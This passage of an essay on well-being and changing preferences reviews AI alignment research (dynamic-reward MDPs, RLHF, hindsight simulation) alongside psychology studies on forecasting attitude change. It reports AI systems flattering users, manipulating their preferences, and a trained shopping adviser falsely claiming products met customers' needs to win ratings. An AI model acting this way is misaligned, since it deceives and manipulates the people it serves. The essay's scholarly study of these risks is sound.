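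In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with mistakes that people discover. If a chatbot encourages a man to resign in a temper, he may be delighted that evening but regret it a month later, and a later rating would record his regret. But a later rating doesn't show how he came to be satisfied. If months of flattery had left him wanting only praise from a chatbot, he might be very satisfied with one that flattered him.

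Carroll, Foote and colleagues had described this problem a year earlier in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than nagging her about her diet, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. By the end she approves of this outcome, which would have horrified her at the start.

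### A reward that changes with the person

Researchers usually describe the task of an AI system like Alice's as a Markov decision process. At each step t, the world is in some state sₜ, the system takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A reward function scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total score.

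A standard Markov decision process has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θₜ for the person's "cognitive state" at step t, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so R(θ; s, a, s′) is the score the person would give a step if she were in state θ. They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

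The instruction to maximise reward is now ambiguous, because the same person can score the same step differently at different times. The two sums below are natural ways to make it precise for a process with H steps. Each runs from t = 0 to t = H − 1, and the best policy is the one that maximises its expected value.

- Initial reward: Σ R(θ₀; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Real-time reward: Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

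The initial-reward and real-time objectives differ only in which preferences they use to score each step. The first uses θ₀, the person's preferences at the start, and the second uses θₜ, her preferences when the step happens.

Suppose an AI system can help Mira either settle in the city or move to the farm, and that each step is a year. She would rate every year in the city 6. She would rate her first year on the farm 2, because she would still have her old attitudes, and every later year 8. Over ten years, initial reward totals 60 for the city and 20 for the farm, so a system that maximizes it should help her stay. Real-time reward totals 60 for the city and 2 + 9 × 8 = 74 for the farm, so a system that maximizes it should help her move.

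### How far the likeness goes

These results match those of the two subjectivist views. The initial-reward objective scores every history the system could bring about by one fixed set of attitudes, while the real-time objective scores each history by the attitudes held in that history.

But Mira has the same initial attitudes whether she stays or moves, so the initial-reward objective corresponds only to the version of actual-world subjectivism that counts attitudes at the time of choice. The real-time objective likewise corresponds to the version of same-world subjectivism that counts attitudes during each part of a life. It leaves out what Mira would think of the farm in old age, and it adds up scores for separate years, whereas Bykvist's ratings apply to whole lives.

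The likeness is also weaker because θ includes beliefs. If the system convinced Mira that the neighbours who mock her were fond of her, she would score her years on the farm higher, and the real-time total would rise. A same-world subjectivist can object that Mira wanted to be liked and isn't. The subjectivist can distinguish a change in what Mira wants (a preference shift) from a change in what she believes will satisfy her, but the real-time objective treats the two alike.

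Adding up real-time rewards also requires a common scale for Mira's attitudes before and after she changes, which her comparisons don't provide. If we added 10 to every score she would give as a farmer, the scores would fit her comparisons just as well, but the ten-year total for moving would rise by 90.

Finally, subjectivism is a theory of what makes a life go well, not of what a machine should maximise. A same-world subjectivist who thinks that Mira would be better off on the farm can still think it wrong for a company to influence her until she wants to go. The subjectivist might also doubt that anyone can measure Mira's attitudes well enough to maximise them safely.

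### Systems that gain by changing people

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already optimize something like the real-time objective. These systems usually get their reward from engagement, such as clicks, and people click according to the preferences they have at that moment.

In their main example, such a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. Bob would now score being shown them at −100, but once converted he would score it at 100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. Over three steps, the real-time objective gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for converting him and 0 for leaving him alone, so the system should convert him. The initial-reward objective gives −300 for converting him, so the system should leave him alone.

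Initial reward gives the right result here only because Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function. If he were, the best policy by that standard would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the system periodically might not help, because Bob would keep expressing the preferences that the system had preserved.

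The initial-reward objective can even reward a system for changing someone. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it and would score each step of that life at −10. By his initial preferences, the system should encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him for ever. Actual-world subjectivism has the same difficulty with choices like Clara's, but here a machine acts on the result.

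The system's optimisation horizon, Carroll and colleagues' term for how far ahead it looks, also matters. In Mira's case, real-time reward over two years is 12 for the city and 10 for the farm. Over three years it is 18 for each, and over four years the farm leads by 26 to 24. With a two-year horizon, then, moving her would not increase total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average real-time reward after the change would exceed the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy on the real-time objective affects how her preferences develop.

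A shorter horizon is not a complete solution, because a system that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend clickbait. People click on it right away and only later stop trusting the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for scoring what a system does. The table summarises which preferences each objective uses and their criticism of it.

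| Objective | Preferences it uses | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Often rewards changing her preferences |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores her earlier objections, so there is even less to discourage changing her |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock her preferences in or make her miserable later, and can still reward changing her |
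| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment if the system had done nothing | Gives up on helping her preferences to improve beyond that course, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided that the system leaves their development as it would have been without it | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
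| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must decide which set is correct, and satisfying it may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every set that she could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

They liken standard RLHF for language models to final reward, because annotators judge a response after seeing it. An annotator who has just read something flattering or falsely confident judges it while under its influence, which would help to explain sycophancy. They also list this kind of RLHF under myopic reward. They acknowledge that the correspondences depend on simplifications. For a single short response, it makes little difference whether the judgement is called final or immediate.

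Natural shifts reward does not correspond exactly to either actual-world or same-world subjectivism. It judges Mira's life on the farm by the attitudes she would have had if the system had left her alone. If the system does act, those attitudes belong neither to the actual world nor to the world in which she lives the life being judged. Using them makes sense as a safeguard against manipulation, but it is hard to see why they would make anything good for her.

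Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. It lets the system follow a policy only if the policy is "unambiguously desirable", meaning at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the system should pick one that can't be made better according to some of these reward functions without being made worse according to others.

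If Mira would stay in the city without the system, it is not allowed to help her move, because by her attitudes in the city, staying rates a 6 and moving a 2. If she would move without it, it is not allowed to persuade her to stay, because by her attitudes on the farm, moving rates an 8 and staying a 3. So it leaves her where she would have been. It is also not allowed to help Nora become independent, because by her present attitudes, independence rates a 1 and dependence a 6.

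Carroll and colleagues defend this caution on the ground that it guarantees no harm to any of the person's possible selves. Bykvist's case of the surgeon and the café owner suggests that the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In that case, a woman would prefer the surgeon's life whichever of the two lives she led. If she would run a café without the system, then under ParetoUD it is unambiguously desirable to steer her into surgery. But she would have rated her own life 6 as a café owner, and she rates it 0 as a surgeon. A same-world subjectivist will therefore say that the system has made her worse off, even though every self she could have had would approve of the change. ParetoUD in effect uses the principle about such preferences that Bykvist rejects.

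The faults in the table come from small invented examples, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows the person's reward functions and how they change. The examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in real use. Their most useful observation for the theory of well-being is that our judgement of a case can change while the mathematics stays the same. For example, converting Bob can seem desirable if we keep the numbers and change the story. Subjectivists faced the same problem with Faith, whose pill seems bad for her, and the depressed man, whose medicine seems good for him.

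### Extrapolating what people would want

The privileged objective is compatible with idealised preference, since designers could decide that the correct preferences are those a person would have if she were better informed. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is much older than RLHF. It takes its name from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to say what a very powerful AI should aim at.

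LessWrong's wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A wouldn't help him. His decision was to take box A, but his volition was to take box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

A newer page on LessWrong, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, summarises the full proposal. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up more closely together. It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires on which people converged.

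The diamond is an easy case because Fred wants the same thing before and after he learns where it is. He was mistaken about the means, like Williams's man with the bottle of petrol. The proposal's other conditions change much more than what a person knows. If Mira were more like the person she wished to be, she might have different attitudes, and if she wishes to be someone who loves her work in the city, her extrapolated self may care even less for farming. The proposal also relies on agreement between idealised people, and Carlsmith doubts that even one person's idealised selves would agree. Yudkowsky did not offer it as an account of what is good for a particular person. Designers who used it for that purpose would face every difficulty a full-information theorist does, and they would also need a machine that could do the extrapolating.

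Preference-learning researchers have tried more modest versions. Tan and colleagues describe models in which a person has settled preferences but doesn't yet know what they are, like someone who has never tasted pineapple, and the system tries to serve the preferences she will discover. In other models, the person has false beliefs about how the world works, and the system infers what she would choose if she understood it correctly. A system could in principle go further and infer what she would come to want if she thought for longer.

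To do any of this, the system must separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Tan and colleagues report a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observing behaviour isn't enough to do this. When Fred takes box A, he may want the diamond and mistakenly think it is there, or he may want an empty box and know that A is empty. Both explanations fit what he does, and the simpler explanation isn't reliably the sensible one. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about people, which partly determine the preferences the system attributes to them.

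### Ratings after simulated consequences

Another approach is to ask people to rate advice after telling them how it would turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They object that in ordinary RLHF, a person who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself affects her prediction. A system can therefore earn a high rating by making her too optimistic.

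They define the person's utility as the discounted sum of the rewards she gets after acting on the advice, where the rewards depend on her preferences, θᴴ. (θᴴ covers only preferences, unlike the θ in a DR-MDP, and it never changes.) In ordinary RLHF, her rating reflects the utility she expects given her beliefs, and the system can influence those beliefs. In RLHS, she rates the advice after seeing a separate simulation's prediction of what she would do and what would follow. The simulation may contain errors, but the developers can keep it from depending on what the system told her, so the system gains nothing by misleading her about the outcome.

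Liang and colleagues trained small open-source language models to advise customers in simulations of shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. A larger language model played the customer and made the comparisons, about 11,000 for each setting. They measured how well customers did by a "true utility". A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature she needed scored −1. If the purchase had the feature, her score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. Someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 would score 0.75.

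When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping adviser on immediate ratings, its ratings rose but the customers' true utility fell below zero. For example, the adviser claimed that televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed when none did. When they trained it on ratings given after simulated outcomes, both ratings and true utility rose.

They then tested two trained shopping advisers on 200 people recruited online. Each person got a shopping task with a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants asked an adviser for information, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product, with returns used as the measure of regret.

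| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the advisers apart until they learned what they had bought. For the first adviser, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done, which resembles OpenAI's experience with its early tests. Liang and colleagues found statistically significant differences in later ratings, true utility and regret, all of them large. The tasks were simple, though. Participants chose from a few set questions and got answers the advisers had generated beforehand, and a language model rather than people made the comparisons used in training.

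RLHS changes the rater's information but not her attitudes. The formal model keeps her preferences fixed, and in the experiment the researchers told each participant what to want. The first adviser's average rating fell by more than a point because people found out that they didn't have the 8K resolution they still wanted. The study is therefore good evidence for Sobel's explanation of the doomed marriage, that a preference based on false beliefs is a poor guide to what a person would want. We can't learn from it which preferences to use when a person's preferences change.

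If we used the method on Mira, she would see a simulation of herself as a contented farmer and then rate the advice to move, but with the attitudes she has in the city. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences because making people experience them would be difficult and sometimes unethical. Simulation is a good substitute for experience when someone is buying a television, but living on a farm would also change Mira's attitudes.

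Hindsight also doesn't protect against a system that changes what people want. An adviser that talked a shopper out of caring about resolution could sell her any television, and she would be pleased with it afterwards. This couldn't happen in the experiment, because the task specified what the shopper required.

### When no preference is better informed

Tan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, which helps when someone's preferences change because she has learned something. But preferences can also change because a person drifts, deliberately takes up a new way of life, goes through a transforming experience or adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases, they argue, the new preferences need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones, so more information gives a system no reason to favor either set.

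They think the obvious alternatives are no better. A system that serves whatever the person currently prefers may have an incentive to shift her preferences. Avoiding that would require telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and they cite Carroll's earlier work to show how hard that is. A system that combined her preferences at different times would have to weight her past, present and future selves, as Pettigrew does.

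This is a convincing objection to using informed preference for everything, since Mira might know both lives thoroughly and still prefer whichever she was living. It doesn't count against same-world subjectivism as an account of well-being, because that view doesn't rely on better information. But a same-world subjectivist can't justify a system that serves Mira's attitudes on the farm by saying she would want this if she knew more.

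Tan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They think reward models are adequate for limited tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. A general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to work out. It would not assume it knew what the person wanted. If she faced a hard choice, it would help her understand the options while staying neutral about which was best. It would let her values change through exploration and reflection but would not manipulate her. They add that current training already does something like this, because annotators judge responses by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They say that methods that train a model on written principles go further.

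An assistant of this kind would describe both lives to Mira as accurately as it could and let her decide. That seems right, and we don't have to choose between the two subjectivist views to say so, just as a friend can help without a theory of well-being. But the assistant still has to distinguish helping Mira's values grow from manipulating her, and subjectivists had trouble drawing the same line for the pill. It might also have to do more than stay neutral with Nora, who would not ask about independence because she sees nothing to ask about.

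### Governing how preferences form

In the January 2026 workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP and try to say which changes in preferences a system should be allowed to cause. They argue that preferences always develop through people's dealings with the world, including with technology, so it is hopeless to ask AI systems not to influence them. They think developers should aim to govern that influence instead.

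Their model improves on the DR-MDP by having separate variables for the person's preferences and her beliefs, so it can distinguish changing what Mira wants from changing what she thinks the farm is like. It also distinguishes what the system does from how its designers have it present information and frame choices. The system's objective is to increase its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints. Kanwal and Tran count objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences as part of well-being, so they are not pure subjectivists.

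- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: by the preferences she has at the end, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: her preferences should stay within a set distance of those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
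- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Some of these constraints would rule out cases that the objectives in the table miss. For example, epistemic integrity would prevent a system from deceiving Mira about her neighbours. But reflective endorsement relies on final preferences, and a person in the desire machine would endorse everything that had happened to her. She would also be perfectly coherent, and the surgeons need not have told her anything false. Only bounded influence, and perhaps empowerment, would rule out the machine.

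Bounded influence measures how far a person's preferences have moved, not whether the change was good for her. One part of the constraint limits the gap between her preferences and the baseline at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on how fast a system may change someone. If Mira would rate farm life 2 under the baseline and comes to rate it 8, the gap is 6 whether she changed her mind overnight or over ten years. The other part limits the sum of these gaps over time. With a limit of 20, a lasting gap of 6 would break the rule in its fourth year, when the sum reached 24, even if Mira was glad of the change. A treatment that cured a man's depression would count towards the limit in the same way as a pill like Faith's. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction,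 and that the limits reflect judgements about which changes are acceptable.

These approaches are at very different stages. Companies have used reward models and users' feedback in products for years, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. Liang and colleagues have trained working models with RLHS, but on narrow advisory tasks. ParetoUD and coherent extrapolated volition are still proposals, and Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch and leave open how to measure most of its quantities. A system that followed their model would have to infer Mira's preferences and beliefs from what she says and does. To apply the limit on influence, it would also have to predict what she would have come to want without the system's influence.

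## Testing a prediction that someone's attitudes will change

A same-world subjectivist who tells Mira that the farm would be better for her is also predicting that she would come to rate farm life 8. If the numbers in her grid are wrong, choosing the right entries is of little use.

### What the prediction claims

Suppose a friend tells Mira that moving would make her love farming, and that she should therefore go. The friend is making three claims:

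- If Mira moves, she will rate farm life 8.
- If she stays, she will go on rating it 2.
- The 8, and not the 2, determines how good farm life would be for her.

If Mira moves, we can ask her what she thinks of the farm, but we can't ask what she would have thought if she had stayed. Her old rating of 2 is some evidence about that. But she might have tired of the city anyway and rated farm life 7 within ten years, in which case moving would have made a difference of only one point. To estimate how she would have rated farm life if she had stayed, we have to assume that her rating would have been similar to her own earlier ones or to those of people who did stay.

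Observation can't establish which rating should count. Two subjectivists could agree about every number in Mira's grid, watch her move and come to love the farm, and still disagree about whether moving was better for her. Faith's pill is a clearer case because its makers could predict her contentment almost perfectly. If someone makes such predictions well, we have good reason to believe them about what people will feel. But Harman's case of the fourteen-year-old shows that a prediction that someone will be glad can be correct and still be a poor reason to act.

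### A thousand people advised to move

Suppose an advice service advises 1,000 city dwellers to move to the country. Of these, 400 move, and a year later 360 of them are glad. The service can truthfully advertise that 90 per cent of the people who took its advice are glad they did.

Mira wants to know how people like her would feel if they moved, and the 600 who stayed may be more like her than the 400 who left. Nobody knows how those 600 would have felt. If none of them would have been glad, the share of all 1,000 who would be glad after moving is 360/1,000, or 36 per cent. If all of them would have been glad, it is (360 + 600)/1,000, or 96 per cent. The service's figures are compatible with anything in between. Advising more people wouldn't narrow this range if the proportions stayed the same, even with 100,000 people.

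The service could narrow the range by assuming something about the people who stayed. If they would have been glad at the same rate as the people who moved, the answer is 90 per cent. But many probably stayed because they expected to dislike the country, and some of them were probably right. If only a quarter of those who stayed would have been glad, the answer is (360 + 150)/1,000, or 51 per cent.

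Missing replies widen the range. Suppose only 300 of the 400 movers answer the survey and 270 of them are glad. The advertised figure is still 90 per cent, but the attitudes of 700 people are now unknown, so the range runs from 27 to 97 per cent.

### Did the choice change the attitude or reveal it?

The fact that 360 movers were glad also doesn't show that moving changed anyone's attitude. They may have liked the idea of farming all along and moved for that reason.

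Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, raised a similar problem about a well-known kind of psychology experiment. A participant rates a set of things, such as posters, chooses between two she rated about equally, and then rates them again. Typically, she rates the poster she chose higher than before and the one she rejected lower. Psychologists had taken this as evidence that choosing changes what people like, perhaps because people want to justify their choices to themselves.

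Chen and Risen showed that the ratings can move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's liking for poster A is a 7 and for poster B a 5, but she first rates them carelessly and gives both a 6. When she has to choose, she will probably take A, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, she is unlikely to make the same errors, so on average she will give A a 7 and B a 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 only because the first ratings were inaccurate.

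They also tested this by having some people give both sets of ratings before they chose. The second ratings still moved towards the option people later chose, and the choice can't have caused this because it hadn't happened yet. Choosing may still change preferences, but to measure how much, a researcher has to subtract the movement found when people rate everything twice before choosing.

Mira's ratings could mislead us in the same way. Suppose she rated farm life 2 after a wet weekend in a barn, but her settled view was closer to 4. If she later rated it 8, her attitude would seem to have changed more than it had.

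### What randomising adds

Now suppose researchers find 1,000 volunteers who are willing either to move or to stay, and choose 500 of them by lottery to move. All 500 move and the others stay. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. A year later, 300 of the movers and 100 of the stayers favour farm life. The researchers can estimate that about 60 per cent of the volunteers would favour it if they moved and about 20 per cent if they stayed, and that moving therefore raises the share by about 40 percentage points.

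This evidence is much better than the advice service's because it includes an estimate of what people would think if they stayed. But the estimate is for a group, and the table shows two ways the volunteers could divide that both fit the results exactly.

| | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Would favour farm life either way | 20% | 0% |
| Would favour it only if they moved | 40% | 60% |
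| Would favour it only if they stayed | 0% | 20% |
| Would not favour it either way | 40% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, a fifth of the volunteers like the idea of farming but would stop liking it if they tried it, while the left-hand column has no such people. The researchers can't tell which column is correct, because each volunteer either moved or stayed. They could compare people who had farmed before with people who hadn't, but this would only give them averages for smaller groups of people more like Mira. Even if Mira took part, they would learn only one of her two possible attitudes.

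The result also applies most directly to people who would let a lottery decide where they live. Mira prefers the city, so she probably would not agree to that.

### Levitt's coin

Experimenters can seldom assign life changes to people at random. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) partly got around this by setting up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin and be told, depending on the result, either to make a change or to leave things as they were. He surveyed them two and six months later. His analysis covers 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship.

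Nobody had to follow the coin toss, but many people did. After two months, people whose toss came up for change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made one than the others. For decisions that independent raters considered important, the difference was only 11 points.

To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt divides the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in how many made the change. For important decisions after six months, he estimates that making the change raised happiness by about 2.2 points. (The scale presumably had ten points, since the average answer was about 7, though he sometimes describes it as having seven.) The coin toss had raised the share who made the change by 11.2 percentage points, which implies that people whose coin came up for change were on average only about 0.24 points happier than the others. Levitt attributes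 this whole difference to the roughly one person in nine whose decision was swayed by the coin.

That is reasonable only if the coin affected people's happiness solely by affecting their decisions. If some people defied it and then felt guilty, for example, the estimate would be wrong. The estimate also applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's books and podcast. Fewer than half of the tosses led to a completed six-month survey. Levitt thinks these problems probably exaggerate the coin's influence on decisions, but he sees less reason to think they badly distort the estimated effect of the decisions on happiness.

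The results for particular decisions are very imprecise. For quitting a job, the estimated gain after six months is 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3. For moving house, the coin had almost no effect on whether people had moved after two months, so Levitt's method divides by a number close to zero. It estimates that moving raised happiness by 56 points on a scale of only about ten, with a standard error of 451, so Mira can learn nothing from this estimate.

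Levitt also asked people after two months whether they had made the correct decision. Those who made a change because of the coin were considerably more likely to say yes, although there was little sign yet that they were happier. The two questions correspond to different parts of Mira's grid. Someone who says she decided correctly is using a single row, as people do when they say they are glad they did something. Levitt's comparison of happiness is closer to the diagonal, because each group reports how it feels while leading its own life. But happiness is only a rough substitute for how much a person favours her life.

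### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised experiment that measured a change in attitude more directly. They paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation raised participants' reported well-being. Participants spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised.

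After the experiment, the people who had deactivated Facebook valued it less, and they still used it much less than the comparison group did. Since both groups lived through the same election, the election can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that a period without Facebook changes how much people in general want it.

It is harder to say what kind of change this was. Some people may have discovered that their evenings were pleasant without Facebook, as Sobel would discover that he loved pineapple. Others may have lost a habit without learning anything. A full-information theorist has a reason to prefer people's later valuation if they learned something, but not if they only lost a habit. Even then, a same-world subjectivist could judge life without Facebook by how people feel about it while living it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate how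 much Facebook benefits its users. Those measures rely on the value people put on a product, and here that value depended on whether they had recently gone without it.

### How well people predict their own feelings

Mira might prefer to rely on her own sense of how she would feel. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) review research on how well people predict their feelings in *Affective Forecasting*. They report that people are usually right about whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel about it and for how long, an error they call the impact bias.

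In one study, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference to their overall happiness, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. Because the assignment was random, this can't be because cheerful people had picked the worse buildings.

Wilson and Gilbert give two main explanations. When people imagine an event, they concentrate on it and forget how much else will occupy them. Mira may picture lambs and mud, but not dentist's appointments or her sister's phone calls. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will come to terms with what happens, because they do much of this without noticing. In one experiment, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had rejected them than if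 a whole team had. They could easily dismiss one person's judgement, but they didn't predict that they would.

This suggests that Mira would adapt to the farm more than she expects, but such adaptation raises the same doubt as the fox's attitude toward the grapes.

#### The dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that the way researchers ask about feelings partly creates the impact bias. In a typical study, researchers ask someone to imagine an event and predict how happy she will be in general after it. Once the event has happened, they ask how happy she is in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misunderstand the first question and predict how they will feel when thinking about the event. If so, researchers are comparing that prediction with a report of how people feel in general.

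They tested this with the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before it, 439 students completed a questionnaire, and they analyzed the answers of the 394 who clearly preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. They answered similar questions about McCain. One to three days after the election, some reported their general happiness and others their happiness about the result.

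In this study and another about exam grades, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about an event. They overestimated only when they predicted how they would feel in general and the researchers later asked how they felt in general without mentioning the event. Most people did misread the general question, and the overestimates shrank when Levine and colleagues made its meaning clearer.

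Levine and colleagues also combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis, which proved more controversial. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that it omitted many studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified or miscoded others, and merged conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern was the same even with the exclusions and recodings that Wilson and Gilbert recommended.

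Whoever is right about the meta-analysis, the distinction that Levine and colleagues draw matters to subjectivists, because they count attitudes towards particular things or lives and not general moods. The dormitory study measured general happiness, so a student could have been right that she would hate her room for a year and wrong only about how much this would affect her mood. Mira could likewise be right that she would be delighted by the farm whenever she thought about it, but wrong that she would be happier overall. Anyone who tests a prediction about her should first decide whether it is about her attitude towards the farm or her general happiness.

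### People who have lived both ways

In the section on full information, the informed Mira tried out both lives and then had to compare them from memory. Some patients have done something similar. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, so some people have lived with one and no longer do.

*Misremembering colostomies?* (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public over the internet. It measured how people valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be rid of a condition. If someone thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight years without one, she values life with it at 8/10, or 0.8.

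Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as people who had never had one. So if experience had given them a lasting appreciation of what that life was like, it did not affect their answers. The researchers suggest that former patients were relying on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them, rather than on accurate memories.

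That may well be right, but former patients could also remember their lives accurately and value them differently now. In Mira's grid, current patients report an entry on the diagonal, while former patients judge the same life from another row. A same-world subjectivist would give priority to current patients because they are living with the condition. A full-information theorist might have expected former patients to be the ideal judges, so the similarity between their judgements and those of people with no experience of the condition is awkward for her. She could reply that former patients are poorly informed if they have forgotten what the life was like.

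The researchers didn't decide at random whose colostomies to reverse, so the two groups of patients may have differed from the start. For instance, people who intensely dislike having a colostomy might be keener to have it reversed. A single survey also can't show how anyone's attitude changed over time.

Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily hopeless*, followed patients with permanent or reversible colostomies for six months, beginning a week after their surgery. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the patients with permanent colostomies would adapt better, and they found that patients adapted to the permanent disability but not to the temporary one.

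Wilson and Gilbert similarly report that people are often happier with clothes they can't return, because they work harder at being content with them. People don't foresee this, and will pay more to shop where they can return things. If the same is true of larger choices, Mira's move could lead to an 8 if she sells her flat in the city and a 5 if she keeps it in case she wants to come back. A prediction about "moving to the farm" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how easily she could undo the move.

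### When only the scale has changed

Sometimes a person's rating changes although her attitude doesn't. Suppose a man in an office job rates his fitness 7 because he compares himself with his colleagues. After a year on a farm he is fitter, but he rates his fitness 5 because he now compares himself with people who carry hay bales all day. He has changed what he means by the numbers. Patients may instead rate themselves higher, saying they are doing very well when they mean "very well for someone this ill".

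*It Must be Awful for Them*, a 2006 paper about ratings of health conditions, explains that people who rate a condition have to interpret the scale as well as judge the condition. How they do this depends partly on their own health. The researchers expected patients to see a larger difference than healthy people do between mild and severe forms of an illness. If so, the paper says, it is too simple to claim that patients overvalue a condition or that other people undervalue it. The paper also notes that people who rate a single item without a comparison tend to give noncommittal answers.

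Researchers have ways to look for such shifts, but each relies on something staying the same. Once Mira is on the farm, they can ask her to rate her old life in the city again. If she gave it a 6 at the time and now says it was a 4 by her present standards, this suggests that her scale has moved by two points. But former colostomy patients seem to misjudge the life they used to lead, and Mira might too.

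Alternatively, they could ask Mira, before and after the move, to rate a stranger's life from the same description. If she rates it 6 in the city and 4 on the farm, her scale may have shifted, or her opinion of such lives may have changed, particularly if the stranger works in an office. Pettigrew found this difficulty when he looked for attitudes that stay fixed while a person's values change.

The researchers could also ask what Mira would give up instead of asking her for points. The time trade-off measures value in years of life, so the difference between current and former patients is hard to attribute to a vague scale. Allcott and colleagues measured how much people valued Facebook in dollars. But these measures have a similar problem, because a year of life or a hundred dollars may itself come to matter more or less to someone. The best evidence would be several measures that agree.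 If Mira rated the farm higher, spoke of it warmly to friends and turned down a good offer to return to the city, a change in how she uses numbers would be unlikely to explain all three.

### Whether machines can predict the change

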